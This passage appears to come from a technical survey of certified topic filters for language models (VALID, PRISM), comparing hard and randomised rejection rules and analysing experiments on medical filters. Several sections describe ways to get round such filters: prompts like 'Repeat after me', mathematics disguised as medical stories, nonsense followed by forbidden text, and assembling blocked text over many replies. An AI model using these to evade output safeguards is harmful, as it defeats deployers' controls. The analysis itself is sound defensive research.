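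Real answers vary, and some long ones will be within a bit or two of the limit by chance. To allow for this, suppose that the tokens in the normal example contribute independently to the log ratio. If the answers become four times as long, the means rise from 5 and 17 to 20 and 68 bits, but the standard deviation only doubles, to 6. Keep the limit one standard deviation above the in-domain mean, so that the hard rule always accepts 84.1 per cent of in-domain answers. The randomised rule then accepts:

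| Length relative to the first example | Standard deviation (bits) | In-domain answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 91.3% |
| 4 | 6 | 88.7% |
| 100 | 30 | 85.2% |

The coin's benefit shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the length, because the answers spread out and fewer of them are just above the limit. Its harm shrinks much faster. At four times the original length, the randomised rule accepts about one off-topic answer in 800 million. For long answers, the coin is therefore a small improvement that barely worsens classification, provided that the limit is far below the off-topic ratios. Tokens in real text aren't independent, so the spread may grow faster and the benefit may be even smaller.

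Randomising the decision changes the outcome most for short answers, but these are also hard to classify with any likelihood ratio. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues found that questions to a question-answering system were often too short for the ratio to work on them directly, so they had the fine-tuned model write an answer and then scored the question and answer together. VALID can't do this, because an attacker could use the question to influence a guide that scored it.

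### Answers of different lengths

The proof that the randomised rule can't have the higher best J assumed answers of one length, and it needs a small correction when lengths vary. A bonus of B bits raises the limit from kN to kN + B, which adds much more per token for a short answer than for a long one. The randomised rule is therefore an average of hard rules with limits of the form kN + b, and VALID uses only the rules with b = 0.

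An invented test set shows that this can matter. Half of its in-domain answers have two tokens and a log ratio of 3.5 bits per token, and the other half have 40 tokens and 2 bits per token. All the off-topic answers have 40 tokens and 3.2 bits per token. No value of k separates the in-domain answers from the off-topic ones, because a k high enough to accept the short in-domain answers also accepts the off-topic ones, and VALID's best J is 0.5.

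With k = 3, the short in-domain answers are 1 bit over the limit and the off-topic ones are 8 bits over. The randomised rule accepts half of the former and 1 in 256 of the latter, so its J is 0.746, higher than that of any per-token threshold. But a hard limit of 3N + 1 bits separates the answers perfectly, with a certificate only twice as loose as at 3N. The randomised rule gained by accepting some short answers slightly over the limit, which a deterministic rule can also do. This fits Emde and colleagues' suggestion that a more flexible function of length might classify better than kN.

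### When a deployer would notice the difference

If the certificate permits the threshold k that classifies best, a deployer has no reason to use the randomised rule. The choice between the rules matters when the target ε requires a lower k. In the medical experiment, lowering k to meet an ε of 10⁻⁵ raised the false rejection rate from 1 per cent at the best threshold to 15 per cent.

The randomised rule could recover some of that 15 per cent, but only answers within a few bits of the limit. If the certificate lowers k by one bit per token, a 40-token answer that would only just have passed at the best threshold is now 40 bits over the limit, and the randomised rule accepts it about once in 10¹² times. A three-token answer in the same position is 3 bits over and is accepted one time in eight.

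The deployer could instead keep the deterministic rule and raise each answer's limit by 1.44 bits, which would loosen the certificate from 10⁻⁵ to about 2.7 × 10⁻⁵. This would accept at least as many in-domain answers as the randomised rule, as long as in-domain answers of each length become rarer the further they are above the limit.

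## What experiments with certified rejection have measured

All published measurements of certified topic filters use the hard-threshold rule. They still give some information about the randomised rule, because its acceptance probability depends only on how far an answer lies above the limit. Emde and colleagues tested VALID in three domains and trained a guide from scratch for each.

| Domain | Proposal model L | Guide G | Out-of-domain text |
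|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma-2, 2 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 33.7 million parameters | Film reviews, sentences from a test of inference, an old Bible |
| Computer-science news | Gemma-2, 2 billion, fine-tuned | 109.3 million | The same, plus newsgroup posts on other subjects |
| Medical questions | Llama-3, 8 billion | 184 million | SQuAD without its medical topics |

In the first two domains, each test text is 256 tokens long. The first half is the prompt, and the filter judges the second half. In the medical domain, the prompts are questions, and the in-domain test answers come from PubMedQA, a collection of questions about biomedical research. The medical guide was trained on about 200,000 PubMedQA pairs and then on answers that L had generated to PubMedQA questions.

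In every domain, when k was set so that the filter rejected 10 per cent of in-domain texts, at least 95 per cent of out-of-domain texts had a certificate below 10⁻¹⁰. This is less impressive than it sounds for the 128-token continuations, because even an unfiltered model gives almost any ordinary text of that length a probability below 10⁻¹⁰.

### The constriction ratio

To allow for this, Emde and colleagues compare the certificate for the filtered system M with a certificate for L alone. They call the quotient the constriction ratio:

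CR = ε(y) for L / ε(y) for M.

A ratio of 1,000 would mean that the filter had tightened the bound a thousandfold. The numerator should be the highest probability L assigns to the answer y under any prompt, but nobody can compute that maximum, and the only proven bound on it is 1. Emde and colleagues therefore use L(y|x), where x is the ordinary prompt paired with y in the dataset. A hostile prompt, such as "Repeat after me" followed by y, could make y much more likely, perhaps with a probability close to 1. The approximation therefore makes L look safer than it is and understates the ratio.

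It also makes the constriction ratio a familiar quantity. With one attempt, the certificate for M is c × G(y), so

CR = L(y|x) / (c × G(y)) = r/c.

The constriction ratio is the factor by which the likelihood ratio exceeds the cap. Its logarithm is positive exactly when the hard rule rejects the answer, so the share of out-of-domain answers with a positive log ratio is the true rejection rate. The constriction ratio measures how far above the cap the rejected answers lie, so a high value is not separate evidence that the certificates are tight.

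Emde and colleagues also found that constriction was strongest for the out-of-domain texts that L was most likely to generate, which they count as a strength of VALID. Some of this effect follows from the definition of constriction as a ratio with L(y|x) as the numerator.

### Dataset answers and generated answers

The best medical result was a J of 0.98 at k = 5.35, measured on answers from the datasets, with a median constriction ratio of 10¹⁹. When Emde and colleagues lowered k until the filter rejected 10 per cent of in-domain answers, the median rose to about 10²⁴, and 99 per cent of out-of-domain answers had a ratio above 10^6.3.

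The in-domain and out-of-domain certificates overlapped more in this domain than in the other two, because SQuAD answers are short and short answers have higher probabilities. When Emde and colleagues resampled both sets to have the same spread of lengths, between 15 and 38 tokens, the gap between the certificates widened.

A deployed filter, however, evaluates answers that L generates, and the separation is worse on those. The table gives the base-10 logarithm of the constriction ratio for out-of-domain answers that L generated, using the 184-million-parameter guide.

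| False rejection rate | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −198 | −10 | 43 |
| 5% | −42 | 18 | 162 |
| 10% | −8 | 33 | 229 |
| 20% | 3 | 50 | 302 |

A negative value means that the answer passes. At a false rejection rate of 1 per cent, the filter lets through more than half of the out-of-domain answers, whereas it stopped 99 per cent of out-of-domain dataset answers at the same rate. To stop 90 per cent of out-of-domain answers, it has to reject between 10 and 20 per cent of in-domain ones. Emde and colleagues describe these results as in line with the earlier ones, which seems to overstate the similarity. They report that classification was best at a median ratio of 10⁴⁰, which falls between the last two rows.

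At a false rejection rate of 10 per cent, the median log ratio was lowest, at 24, for the smallest guide, which had 27 million parameters. It was 35 for the guide with 60 million parameters and 33 for the full-sized guide. Emde and colleagues suspect that the full-sized guide had begun to overfit its limited data, though it still gave the best domain certificates.

On a toy task of sorting characters, a small specialised model tested as a replacement for the whole system completed 60 to 67 per cent of sequences correctly, compared with 91 to 93 per cent for L.

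### What a domain certificate costs

The medical filter met an ε of 10⁻⁵ on its test set while rejecting 15 per cent of in-domain dataset answers. To measure how this affects usefulness, Emde and colleagues devised a certified version of the PubMedQA benchmark. L chooses yes, no or maybe for each question, and the filter separately judges the long answer supplied with the dataset. A question counts as correct only if L chose correctly and the filter accepted the long answer.

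Without the filter, L scored 73.4 per cent. With it, the score fell to 66.7 per cent at an ε of 10⁻⁵ and to 47.7 per cent at 10⁻¹⁰. A working chatbot's performance would probably fall more, because the test never applied the filter to answers that L wrote, and generated answers are harder to separate.

The filter transferred badly to a second medical benchmark, the medicine-related part of the MMLU exam questions. The certified score there was 37.1 per cent at an ε of 1, which is no restriction on probability at all, and 14.1 per cent at 10⁻¹⁰. With a looser threshold the system scored 65 per cent, so the filter was rejecting many correct answers. Emde and colleagues attribute this to a difference in style between exam answers and the PubMedQA text that the guide had learned from. (These figures replace erroneous ones in an earlier version of the paper.)

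Allowing five attempts roughly halved false rejections when k was above 2, and it loosens each certificate by only 2.32 bits. For a 40-token answer, raising k by 0.06 bits per token would loosen the certificate about as much.

### PRISM and its four training losses

A guide trained from scratch needs a lot of in-domain text, which many deployers lack. Zhang and colleagues' method, PRISM, starts instead from a pretrained model. The guide is the 1-billion-parameter Llama-3.2, and L is again the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3. A pretrained model assigns fairly high probability to all fluent text, so they tune the guide on 20,000 in-domain pairs from PubMedQA and about 20,000 out-of-domain answers. The out-of-domain answers come from SQuAD, ShareGPT (users' conversations with ChatGPT) and Magpie (synthetic conversations written by a larger Llama model).

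They compare four training losses:

- Gradient ascent (PRISM-GA) raises the log probability of in-domain answers and lowers that of out-of-domain answers.
- Negative preference optimisation (PRISM-NPO) does the same, but the downward pressure fades once an out-of-domain answer is much less probable than under a fixed reference model.
- Direct preference optimisation (PRISM-DPO) works on pairs, and rewards the guide for raising the in-domain answer relative to the out-of-domain one, again measured against a reference model.
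- Binary classification (PRISM-BC) adds an output layer that gives the whole answer a single score, high for medical text and low for anything else.

Zhang and colleagues use the untuned Llama, the released VALID guide, and VALID guides they retrained on 5,000 to 20,000 pairs as baselines. They choose k by maximising J on a validation set and use one attempt in the main tests. They write the median constriction ratio without a logarithm, but some values are negative, so the figures must be logarithms.

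| Guide | J, dataset answers | J, generated answers | Median log ratio, dataset answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned Llama | 0.17 | 0.01 | −365 |
| VALID, 200,000 pairs | 0.90 | 0.81 | 155 |
| VALID, 20,000 pairs | 0.92 | 0.83 | 183 |
| PRISM-GA | 0.95 | 0.95 | 14,997 |
| PRISM-NPO | 0.97 | 0.89 | 94 |
| PRISM-DPO | 0.96 | 0.89 | 48 |
| PRISM-BC | 1.00 | 0.90 | 3,217 |

All four PRISM guides classified better than VALID here. The comparison favours them somewhat, because they were trained on text from the same three sources as the out-of-domain test set, while VALID was trained on no out-of-domain text. But PRISM-BC also did better than VALID on two collections of real chatbot conversations that none of the guides had been trained on, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.999 and 0.998, compared with 0.970 and 0.993 for VALID. PRISM-DPO did slightly worse than VALID on the second collection.

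The enormous log ratios for PRISM-GA are a poor measure of safety, because a bound of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ would already be effectively zero. Its loss has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing the probability of out-of-domain text long after the model has separated it from in-domain text. Training stops reducing that probability sooner when the loss includes a reference model. When Zhang and colleagues weakened the reference model's influence on PRISM-DPO a hundredfold, its log ratio rose from 48 to 892 and its false rejection rate rose from 1.6 to 3.7 per cent.

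### Where the guides fail

PRISM-BC is nearly perfect on dataset answers but rejects 8.6 per cent of the in-domain answers that L generates. PRISM-GA rejects only 3.1 per cent of them, so it is the better choice on this more realistic test.

Zhang and colleagues also had a model disguise 100 mathematics problems as medical stories, such as dosage calculations. VALID stopped 86 per cent of them but rejected 17 per cent of genuine medical answers. PRISM-BC made no errors, and PRISM-GA stopped all the problems with a false rejection rate of 0.6 per cent. (The paper prints this rate as 0.06, but its other figures for the same test imply 0.006.) On false medical explanations, PRISM-BC had an area of 0.924, and PRISM-GA had 0.835, slightly below the untuned Llama's 0.841.

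VALID's certificates looked much weaker in these tests than in its own paper. On one of the two collections of real conversations, the filter had to reject more than half of the in-domain answers before its ε fell below 1. The certified PubMedQA scores were also far lower.

| Guide | Score at ε = 10⁻⁵ | Score at ε = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| VALID, in its own paper | 66.7% | 47.7% |
| VALID, rerun by Zhang and colleagues | 31.8% | 0.4% |
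| PRISM-GA | 65.5% | 45.1% |
| PRISM-NPO | 32.3% | 14.3% |
| PRISM-DPO | 28.5% | 13.2% |
| PRISM-BC | 72.4% | 72.4% |

Zhang and colleagues used the released guide and do not explain the gap. The most likely cause is the set of forbidden answers, since a single answer to which the guide assigns high probability can force k down for the whole system. They acknowledge that some medical entries may have remained in the Magpie data after filtering, and a medical answer mislabelled as forbidden would have this effect. If so, the two papers' values of ε are not comparable, although both describe a medical filter with the same guide.

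### When the guide's score is not a probability

PRISM-BC has the best certified scores, and VALID's theorem can apply to it too. The proof requires only a positive number G(y) that does not depend on the prompt. The raw output of a classifier can be negative, so a deployer would first have to convert it, for instance by taking its exponential. The bound M(y|x) ≤ ε then holds for PRISM-BC as it does for VALID.

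The bound on one answer still holds, but the assurance about answers that nobody tested is weaker. A language model's probabilities sum to one, so at most 1,000 answers can have a probability above 0.001. The guide must therefore give nearly all long strings a low probability, including strings that no test set contains. A classifier's scores need not sum to one, so it could give a high score to half of all possible strings. Zhang and colleagues see little need to train on nonsense, because they expect L to write grammatical text. But an attacker can ask L for nonsense followed by something forbidden.

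A classifier also can't support the bound on the total probability of forbidden answers, which requires a true probability distribution.

The threshold also changes meaning. On a test set of plain mathematics questions, PRISM-BC's best k was −1.1. If the score is at most 1, as a classifier's estimated probability would be, the cap for a 40-token answer is at most 2⁻⁴⁴, about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. The filter then rejects every 40-token answer to which L assigns a probability above the cap, however medical the answer is. Part of the certificate would come from rejecting answers because L assigns them high probability, and lowering L's temperature might make the filter reject nearly everything. This could also explain the extra false rejections on generated answers, since L tends to assign higher probability to its own text than to text written by people.

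On the disguised mathematics problems, the best k was 12.8 and the median log ratio was 444. If those are powers of ten, the median problem had a score below 10⁻⁴⁴⁴, which can't be a realistic estimate of the chance that a text is medical. Such a score may sort answers very well, but its size reflects how aggressively the model was trained.

### No direct comparison exists

No published experiment appears to compare the hard and randomised rules under the same certificate. Both domain-certification papers use only the hard rule. Vyas and colleagues introduced the randomised version, but their image experiment used the hard one and their language experiment combined models token by token. *Anchored Decoding* compares its method with four other ways of preventing copying, but not with either rule.

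The most closely related algorithm is in *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement*. It uses a fixed limit for one kind of guarantee and random acceptance for another. The random version's acceptance probability contains a square root, so it corresponds to the exponent β = 0.5, which does not preserve VALID's bound. This version is designed to limit the average log ratio instead. Even a test of the algorithm's two versions would therefore compare different guarantees.

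### An estimate from the published numbers

The published constriction ratios allow a rough estimate, not a measurement, of how often the randomised rule accepts an answer above the cap. With one attempt, the constriction ratio is r/c, and the rule accepts such an answer with probability c/r, the inverse of that ratio.

For the medical filter, tested on dataset answers at a false rejection rate of 10 per cent, 99 per cent of out-of-domain answers have a ratio above 10^6.3. The randomised rule would accept each of these less than once in two million tries. Its true rejection rate could be at most 1 percentage point lower than the hard rule's, and the difference would probably be under a tenth of a point.

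The effect on in-domain answers depends on the share that lies just above the limit. Between the best threshold and the stricter one, the median ratio rose by 5.23 powers of ten, or 17.4 bits. It rose only because the cap fell, so the limit for a typical out-of-domain answer must have dropped by about 17.4 bits. The stricter threshold rejected another 9 per cent of in-domain answers. If in-domain answers are about as long as out-of-domain ones, roughly 0.5 per cent of them lie within each bit of that drop. The random bonus averages 1.44 bits, so the randomised rule would accept about 0.75 percentage points more in-domain answers, and the false rejection rate would fall from 10 to a little over 9 per cent.

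In-domain answers are longer, which spreads them over more bits and lowers the estimate. They are probably also denser near the stricter limit than they are on average, which raises it.

The same method gives lower figures for generated answers. Their median log ratio is 18 at a false rejection rate of 5 per cent, 33 at 10 per cent and 50 at 20 per cent, so each bit contains only 0.10 to 0.18 per cent of in-domain answers. Based on the percentiles, each bit contains about 0.3 per cent of out-of-domain answers.

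| Medical filter at 10% false rejection | Extra in-domain answers accepted | Extra out-of-domain answers accepted | Change in J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset answers | about 0.75 points | under 0.1 points | about +0.007 |
| Generated answers | 0.1 to 0.3 points | about 0.4 points | −0.003 to −0.001 |

The randomised rule might make classification very slightly worse on generated answers. The threshold that gives a false rejection rate of 10 per cent is already close to the best one for those answers, which leaves little room for improvement.

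A deployer with a fixed ε can make a similar estimate from the certified benchmark. Tightening ε from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰, a change of 16.6 bits, lost 19 points on PubMedQA, or 1.1 points per bit. Randomising the rejection rule would therefore recover about 1.7 points if in-domain answers were as long as the forbidden answer that determines k. If they were three times as long, tightening ε would have moved their limits three times as far, and the gain would be about half a point.

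The difference should be too small to notice for Shakespeare and computer-science news, because a bonus of 1.44 bits over 128 tokens is about 0.01 bits per token.

### An experiment that would settle it

The experiment would need few resources. Emde has posted medical guide models on Hugging Face, and the proposal model and test sets are also public. With one attempt per prompt, the researcher needs only each answer's length, log ratio and label, and can run both rules on the same file.

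The two rules must have matched certificates, so the researcher should fix ε, compute k from one set of forbidden answers, and use that k for both. Choosing the best k for each rule separately would make the certificates unequal and answer a different question. It would also help to include a hard rule with 1.44 extra bits per answer, reported with its looser certificate, and a randomised rule with a cut-off chosen on separate data.

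The results should be split by answer length, because averaging in thousands of long answers on which the two rules agree could hide a real benefit for short ones. Both papers excluded medical-test answers of fewer than ten tokens from their analysis, so the experiment should include those that a reader can label with confidence. It should also analyse dataset and generated answers separately, because the filter performs very differently on them.

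A researcher can compute the randomised rule's expected rejection rate exactly, without simulating its random decisions, by averaging 1 − min(1, c/r) over the answers. If answers are spread evenly above the limit, this halves the variance of the estimated difference between the rules, the same reduction as doubling the test set.

With 1,000 in-domain dataset answers, a gain of 0.75 points would have a standard error of about 0.2 points, so the experiment could detect it. The predicted gain on generated answers is only about twice its standard error at that size, so several thousand prompts would be better. PubMedQA can supply them, since training a guide on 20,000 pairs, as in PRISM, leaves about 180,000 for testing.

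Testing several attempts per prompt would take more work, because the researcher would have to generate many proposals for each prompt and estimate how often each rule accepts one. It could show whether the coin helps when L keeps proposing answers slightly above the limit, since the hard rule always rejects such answers but the randomised rule may accept them.

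## Worst-case prompts, repeated queries and reproducible decisions

The two rules share a certificate, but a certificate is only an upper limit, and they approach it differently. With one attempt, the hard rule returns an answer y with probability L(y|x) if that is at most c × G(y), and otherwise never. Its worst case is therefore

the largest L(y|x) among prompts x for which L(y|x) ≤ c × G(y),

as Emde and colleagues state in their Lemma 4. The randomised rule returns y with probability min(L(y|x), c × G(y)). Once any prompt makes L(y|x) as large as c × G(y), the rule reaches the certificate itself.

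Suppose that an answer has a certificate of 10⁻⁹ and that only five prompts exist.

| L(y\|x) | Hard rule returns y | Randomised rule returns y |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹² |
| 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.001 | 0 | 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 | 0 | 10⁻⁹ |

The hard rule's worst case is half the certificate, while the randomised rule reaches the certificate under three of the five prompts. With only the first two prompts, the rules would have the same worst case.

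The hard rule's slack is probably tiny with real prompts, because there are so many possible prompts that some are likely to put L(y|x) just below the cap. If the probabilities under 1,000 prompts were spread evenly across ten bits around the cap, the closest one under the cap would be about 0.01 bits below it, or less than 1 per cent. A deployer therefore can't claim a smaller certificate for the hard rule.

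The rules differ more in how many prompts come close to the limit. Emde and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "The cow drinks milk". A prompt that asks L to repeat the sentence makes it very probable, so the filter rejects it. A broad question about which animal drinks milk makes it improbable, so the filter may accept it. The hard rule can return an off-topic answer y only under prompts that make y unlikely, and users can't tell how unlikely it must be because they can't see G(y). Emde and colleagues argue that this makes the filtered system harder to attack than L alone. The randomised rule lacks this advantage. Averaged over any mix of prompts, it returns y more often than the hard rule, by c × G(y) times the share of prompts that put y above the cap.

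The difference is larger with several attempts. If a prompt makes L write y every time, the hard rule always abstains, while the randomised rule returns y with probability 1 − (1 − c × G(y))^T, which is almost exactly T × c × G(y) when the certificate is small. For the hard rule to come that close to T × c × G(y), a prompt would have to put L(y|x) just below the cap and also make nearly all of L's other proposals fail.

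### A year of requests

Each certificate covers a single request. If the system handles n requests with up to T attempts each, the probability that y appears at least once is at most

n × T × c × G(y).

The prompts may depend on earlier replies, because the bound for each request holds whatever its prompt is.

The deployer in Emde and colleagues' example handles ten requests a second, or about 3.15 × 10⁸ a year. The table gives upper limits for one forbidden answer, and the certificate already includes the factor of T.

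| Certificate per request | Expected appearances in a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 32 | nearly 100% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.32 | 27% |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 0.003 | 0.3% |
| 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.000003 | 0.0003% |

The recommended ε of 10⁻⁹ therefore allows up to a 27 per cent chance that a given answer appears within the year. To limit that chance to 1 per cent, the deployer would need an ε of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. For the invented 12-token answer with one attempt, the smaller ε lowers the largest permitted k from 2.57 to 2.15.

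These limits assume that every request in the year is a worst-case prompt for the same answer. A cap on requests per user gives a more useful figure. Someone limited to 100 requests a day can send 36,500 a year. If each request has at most a 10⁻⁹ chance of producing the answer, that person has at most a 1 in 27,000 chance of obtaining it within the year.

Both rules have the same limits, but they behave differently when a user repeats a prompt. In the four-answer example, the hard rule never returns the off-topic answer C, while the randomised rule has a 64 per cent chance of returning it at least once in 50 requests.

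The chance of seeing any particular longer answer is negligible, but the randomised rule's occasional acceptances add up across different answers. Suppose that 1 per cent of the year's requests lead to off-topic proposals, each 20 bits over the limit. With one attempt per request, the hard rule returns none of them and the randomised rule returns about three. If the proposals are ten bits over, the randomised rule returns about 3,100.

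### Text gathered from many replies

The sum over requests covers an answer given whole in a single reply, but not a text that a user pieces together from several replies. Near access-freeness, the copyright guarantee that VALID's bound is based on, has the same gap, and Theorem 3.5 of Cohen shows how large it can be.

In Cohen's construction, the safe model answers every prompt with ℓ random bits. A second model stores its training data as a string of bits and returns the ℓ bits starting at the position given in the prompt. Each reply has probability 1 under the second model and 2^(−ℓ) under the safe one. The log ratio is ℓ bits, so the second model meets the definition whenever ℓ is at most k. At eight bits per character, a page of 2,000 characters takes 16,000 bits, so with ℓ = k = 10 a user can recover it word for word in 1,600 prompts.

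A very small k slows the recovery but doesn't prevent it. When k is below 1, the model returns one bit at a time and gives the correct value with probability 2^k/2, which is 0.536 at k = 0.1. The user repeats each prompt and takes the majority answer. About 5,500 repetitions per bit, or 90 million prompts in all, recover the whole page with 99 per cent probability.

The same argument applies to VALID under either rule. At k = 2, a 40-token reply may have a log ratio of 80 bits. The 40-token off-topic text in the artificial example has a probability of 2^(−266) under the guide, so four replies could in principle convey it. Cohen designed the second model to do this, and an ordinary model wouldn't hide a code in medical advice by itself. Short replies are a more ordinary form of the problem. One off-topic token with a guide probability of 0.01 has a certificate of 0.04, while 40 such tokens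 in one answer have a certificate of about 10⁻⁵⁶. The second certificate doesn't cover the same text produced one word at a time over separate replies.

Some experimental evidence suggests that repeated prompting weakens such filters. Cohen describes how Li, Shen and Kawaguchi tested a filter similar to CP-k on image models. They prompted repeatedly with a copied image's original caption and kept the closest match, which raised the rate of copying from 0.4 to 13.6 per cent. Their filter accepted a fixed share of outputs instead of using a fixed k, so CP-k's theorem doesn't apply to it as it stands.

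Cohen proposes a different guarantee, clean-room protection, which covers everything a user does with a model, over any number of prompts. It compares the real model with one whose training data excluded a given work and everything derived from it. If a user would have copied the work with probability at most β using the second model, the guarantee limits the user's probability of copying with the real one to κ. Cohen proves that differentially private training provides this if no copyrighted work contributes to more than one training item. If N is the number of copyrighted works behind the data, and η and δ are the privacy parameters, then

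κ = (e^η × N + 1) × β + N × δ.

The number of prompts doesn't appear, because whatever a user computes from a privately trained model inherits the privacy guarantee.

With η = 5, N = 200,000 and δ = 0, the factor in front of β is about 30 million. Someone willing to accept a 10 per cent risk of copying therefore needs a β of about 3 × 10⁻⁹, and a novelist who wants a risk of 10⁻⁹ needs 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. The paper gives these values as 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁵, which don't follow from its formula. Cohen conjectures that careful people can achieve 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹, but calls the result mostly theoretical and considers it hopeless to build a sufficiently clean dataset for pretraining.

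This solution would be hard to apply to a topic filter. Differential privacy limits the influence of each training document, but a general model learns about tax fraud from thousands of them. The filter's deployer therefore still has to count requests.

### When the same answer gets two verdicts

Once L has proposed an answer to a prompt, the hard rule always makes the same decision about it, so an auditor can check that decision months later. Under the randomised rule, two decisions about an answer with acceptance probability a differ with probability 2a(1 − a). This probability is one half for an answer one bit over the limit and 0.2 per cent for an answer ten bits over.

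A deployer who only needs to explain past decisions can record the random number used in each one. This record doesn't help a user who wants to know why the system gave a colleague an answer but withheld it from her.

The hard rule is only as reproducible as the ratio it uses, and a model can compute slightly different probabilities on different hardware. An error of 0.01 bits may reverse the decision for an answer within 0.01 bits of the limit. The same error changes the randomised rule's acceptance probability by less than 1 per cent.

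### Fixing the coin with a secret key

The deployer can also make the randomised rule repeatable with a keyed hash function, which turns a secret key and a text into a number that looks random to anyone without the key. The deployer applies it to the prompt and answer together, scales the result to lie between 0 and 1, and uses it as u in the test log₂ r ≤ kN + log₂(1/u). The same prompt and answer then always lead to the same decision.

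This changes the meaning of the certificate. For any prompt that a user chooses without knowing the key, the probability of returning y is still at most T × c × G(y), but the probability is now over the choice of key as well as L's sampling. Once the deployer has chosen the key, the filter always accepts or always rejects a given pair of prompt and answer. If it accepts the pair, the system can return the answer with probability as high as L(y|x) on a single attempt, which may be close to 1. With any particular key, the bound therefore no longer holds for every prompt.

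The chance that y appears at least once in n requests is still at most n × T × c × G(y), and repeating a rejected pair doesn't help. But once a prompt succeeds, it keeps working, so the expected number of appearances can far exceed this bound. Changing the key regularly limits this, though decisions then last only as long as the key. The guarantee also requires the key to stay secret and the hash to be indistinguishable from random numbers, neither of which the original proof for the hard rule requires.

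Hashing the answer alone restores a bound for every prompt. Each answer then has one fixed value u(y), and the filter becomes a hard rule with a different limit for each answer:

M(y|x) ≤ T × c × G(y)/u(y).

The deployer can compute this certificate, but it is looser than the usual one. For about one answer in 1,000, the difference is more than ten bits. If the usual single-attempt certificate is ε and suitable prompts can give L(y|x) any value up to 1, the worst-case probability averaged over keys is ε × (1 + ln(1/ε)). At ε = 10⁻¹⁴, that is 33 times the usual certificate.

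### Replacing the coin with a majority vote

Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, give a general method for removing randomness from classifiers that resist altered inputs, so that important decisions are consistent for the same input. The method draws several sets of random numbers in advance, runs the classifier with each set, and takes a majority vote. If the classifier also certifies a radius within which no alteration of the input changes the label, the method takes the median radius.

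Under their theorem, with high probability over the initial draws, the fixed classifier withstands every permitted alteration, except for a small added error and the inputs on which some alteration made the random classifier wrong nearly half the time or more. The number of draws grows with the logarithm of the number of permitted alterations. For prompts of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, with a margin of 0.1 around one half, the formula gives about 115 million draws.

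In an experiment on small images, researchers used networks with random filters in the first layer. Under a standard attack, a vote among 11 networks with fixed filters classified 63.0 per cent of images correctly, compared with 62.5 per cent for a vote over 30 fresh draws of the filters. The researchers trained each of the 11 networks with its own filters, so combining several networks may account for some of this small gain.

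With enough draws, a majority vote over the randomised rejection rule accepts an answer when its acceptance probability is above one half, which means when r is below 2c. The vote therefore acts as a hard threshold with a limit one bit higher and a certificate twice as loose. It preserves the more likely decision, but VALID's certificate depends on the exact size of small acceptance probabilities. A thousand draws fix the limit to within about 0.05 bits for any number of prompts, because each decision depends only on r and the cap. A deployer who wants reproducible decisions could use the hard rule with one extra bit instead.

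### The probability that the filter must use

As Vyas and colleagues state, both proofs assume that the filter can compute the system's actual probability of proposing y. If the system samples from a modified model L′ but computes the ratio with L, the bound for either rule grows by the factor L′(y|x)/L(y|x).

This factor can be large even at ordinary settings. A temperature of τ raises each token's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results. A temperature of 0.2 therefore changes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.88 and 0.12. For a 40-token answer that always takes the more likely of two such tokens, the factor is about five million.

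Truncation has a similar effect. Many systems discard the least likely tokens at each step and share their probability among the rest. If the remaining tokens held 90 per cent of the probability at each step, each becomes 1.11 times as likely, which compounds to a factor of about 38,000 over 100 tokens. Computing the ratio after all such adjustments corrects this. Emde and colleagues sampled without truncation in their medical tests. The requirement applies only to L, so the guide can use any temperature.

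When a model writes hidden reasoning before it answers, the true L(y|x) is an average over every possible piece of reasoning, which nobody can compute. The filter can instead treat the reasoning z that L has just written as part of the prompt and use L(y|x, z). For each z, either rule limits the probability of returning y to c × G(y) per attempt, so the average over z obeys the same limit. However, the reasoning may largely determine the answer, which raises the ratio and causes more rejections.

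Vyas and colleagues faced a similar problem with images, because a diffusion model can reach the same image by many paths. They computed the ratio for the whole path, and the resulting bound also holds for the final image.

### Greedy decoding

Some certified filters depend on greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely next token, making its output reproducible. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) limits its guarantee to a judging model that decodes greedily and leaves sampling as an open problem. The guarantee also assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration data, so it doesn't cover users who adapt their prompts to the filter.

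Under greedy decoding, L(y|x) is 1 for a single answer and 0 for all others. The ratio for the proposed answer is 1/G(y), so the hard rule accepts it if and only if

G(y) ≥ 1/c = 2^(−kN).

This test uses only the guide's score, and requires the geometric mean of the guide's token probabilities to be at least 2^(−k). An answer that fails has a probability of exactly 0 under every prompt, however many requests users send. The same is true of any set of such answers, which removes the problem of adding up their certificates. An answer that passes has no protection, because its certificate is 1 or more.

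The filter also loses the information in L's probabilities. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues found that likelihood under the in-domain model alone was an unreliable score, though they didn't divide it by length as VALID does. In the artificial example, k = 2 now rejects the in-domain text as well, because the guide gives its tokens a probability of 0.05 and the test requires at least 0.25. With k = 5, the required probability falls to about 0.03, and the hard rule separates the two kinds of text again.

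The randomised rule accepts the greedy answer y with probability min(1, c × G(y)). When this probability is below 1, it equals the answer's single-attempt certificate. At k = 5, the ten-token off-topic answer passes about once in 89,000 attempts. If every request in the year were a prompt that made L write this answer, the randomised rule would return it about 3,600 times with one attempt per request, and the hard rule would never return it.

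In exchange, retrying helps under the randomised rule, because the rule draws a new random number for each attempt. An in-domain answer one bit over the limit has a 97 per cent chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

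## Randomised acceptance with several reference models

VALID needs a guide that the deployer trusts, but sometimes there isn't one. A deployer might have code-writing models from three companies and suspect that one model plants security holes, without knowing which. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a randomised filter for this situation. It builds on the copyright filters of Vyas and colleagues, and the deployer has to assume only that some number of the models are safe.

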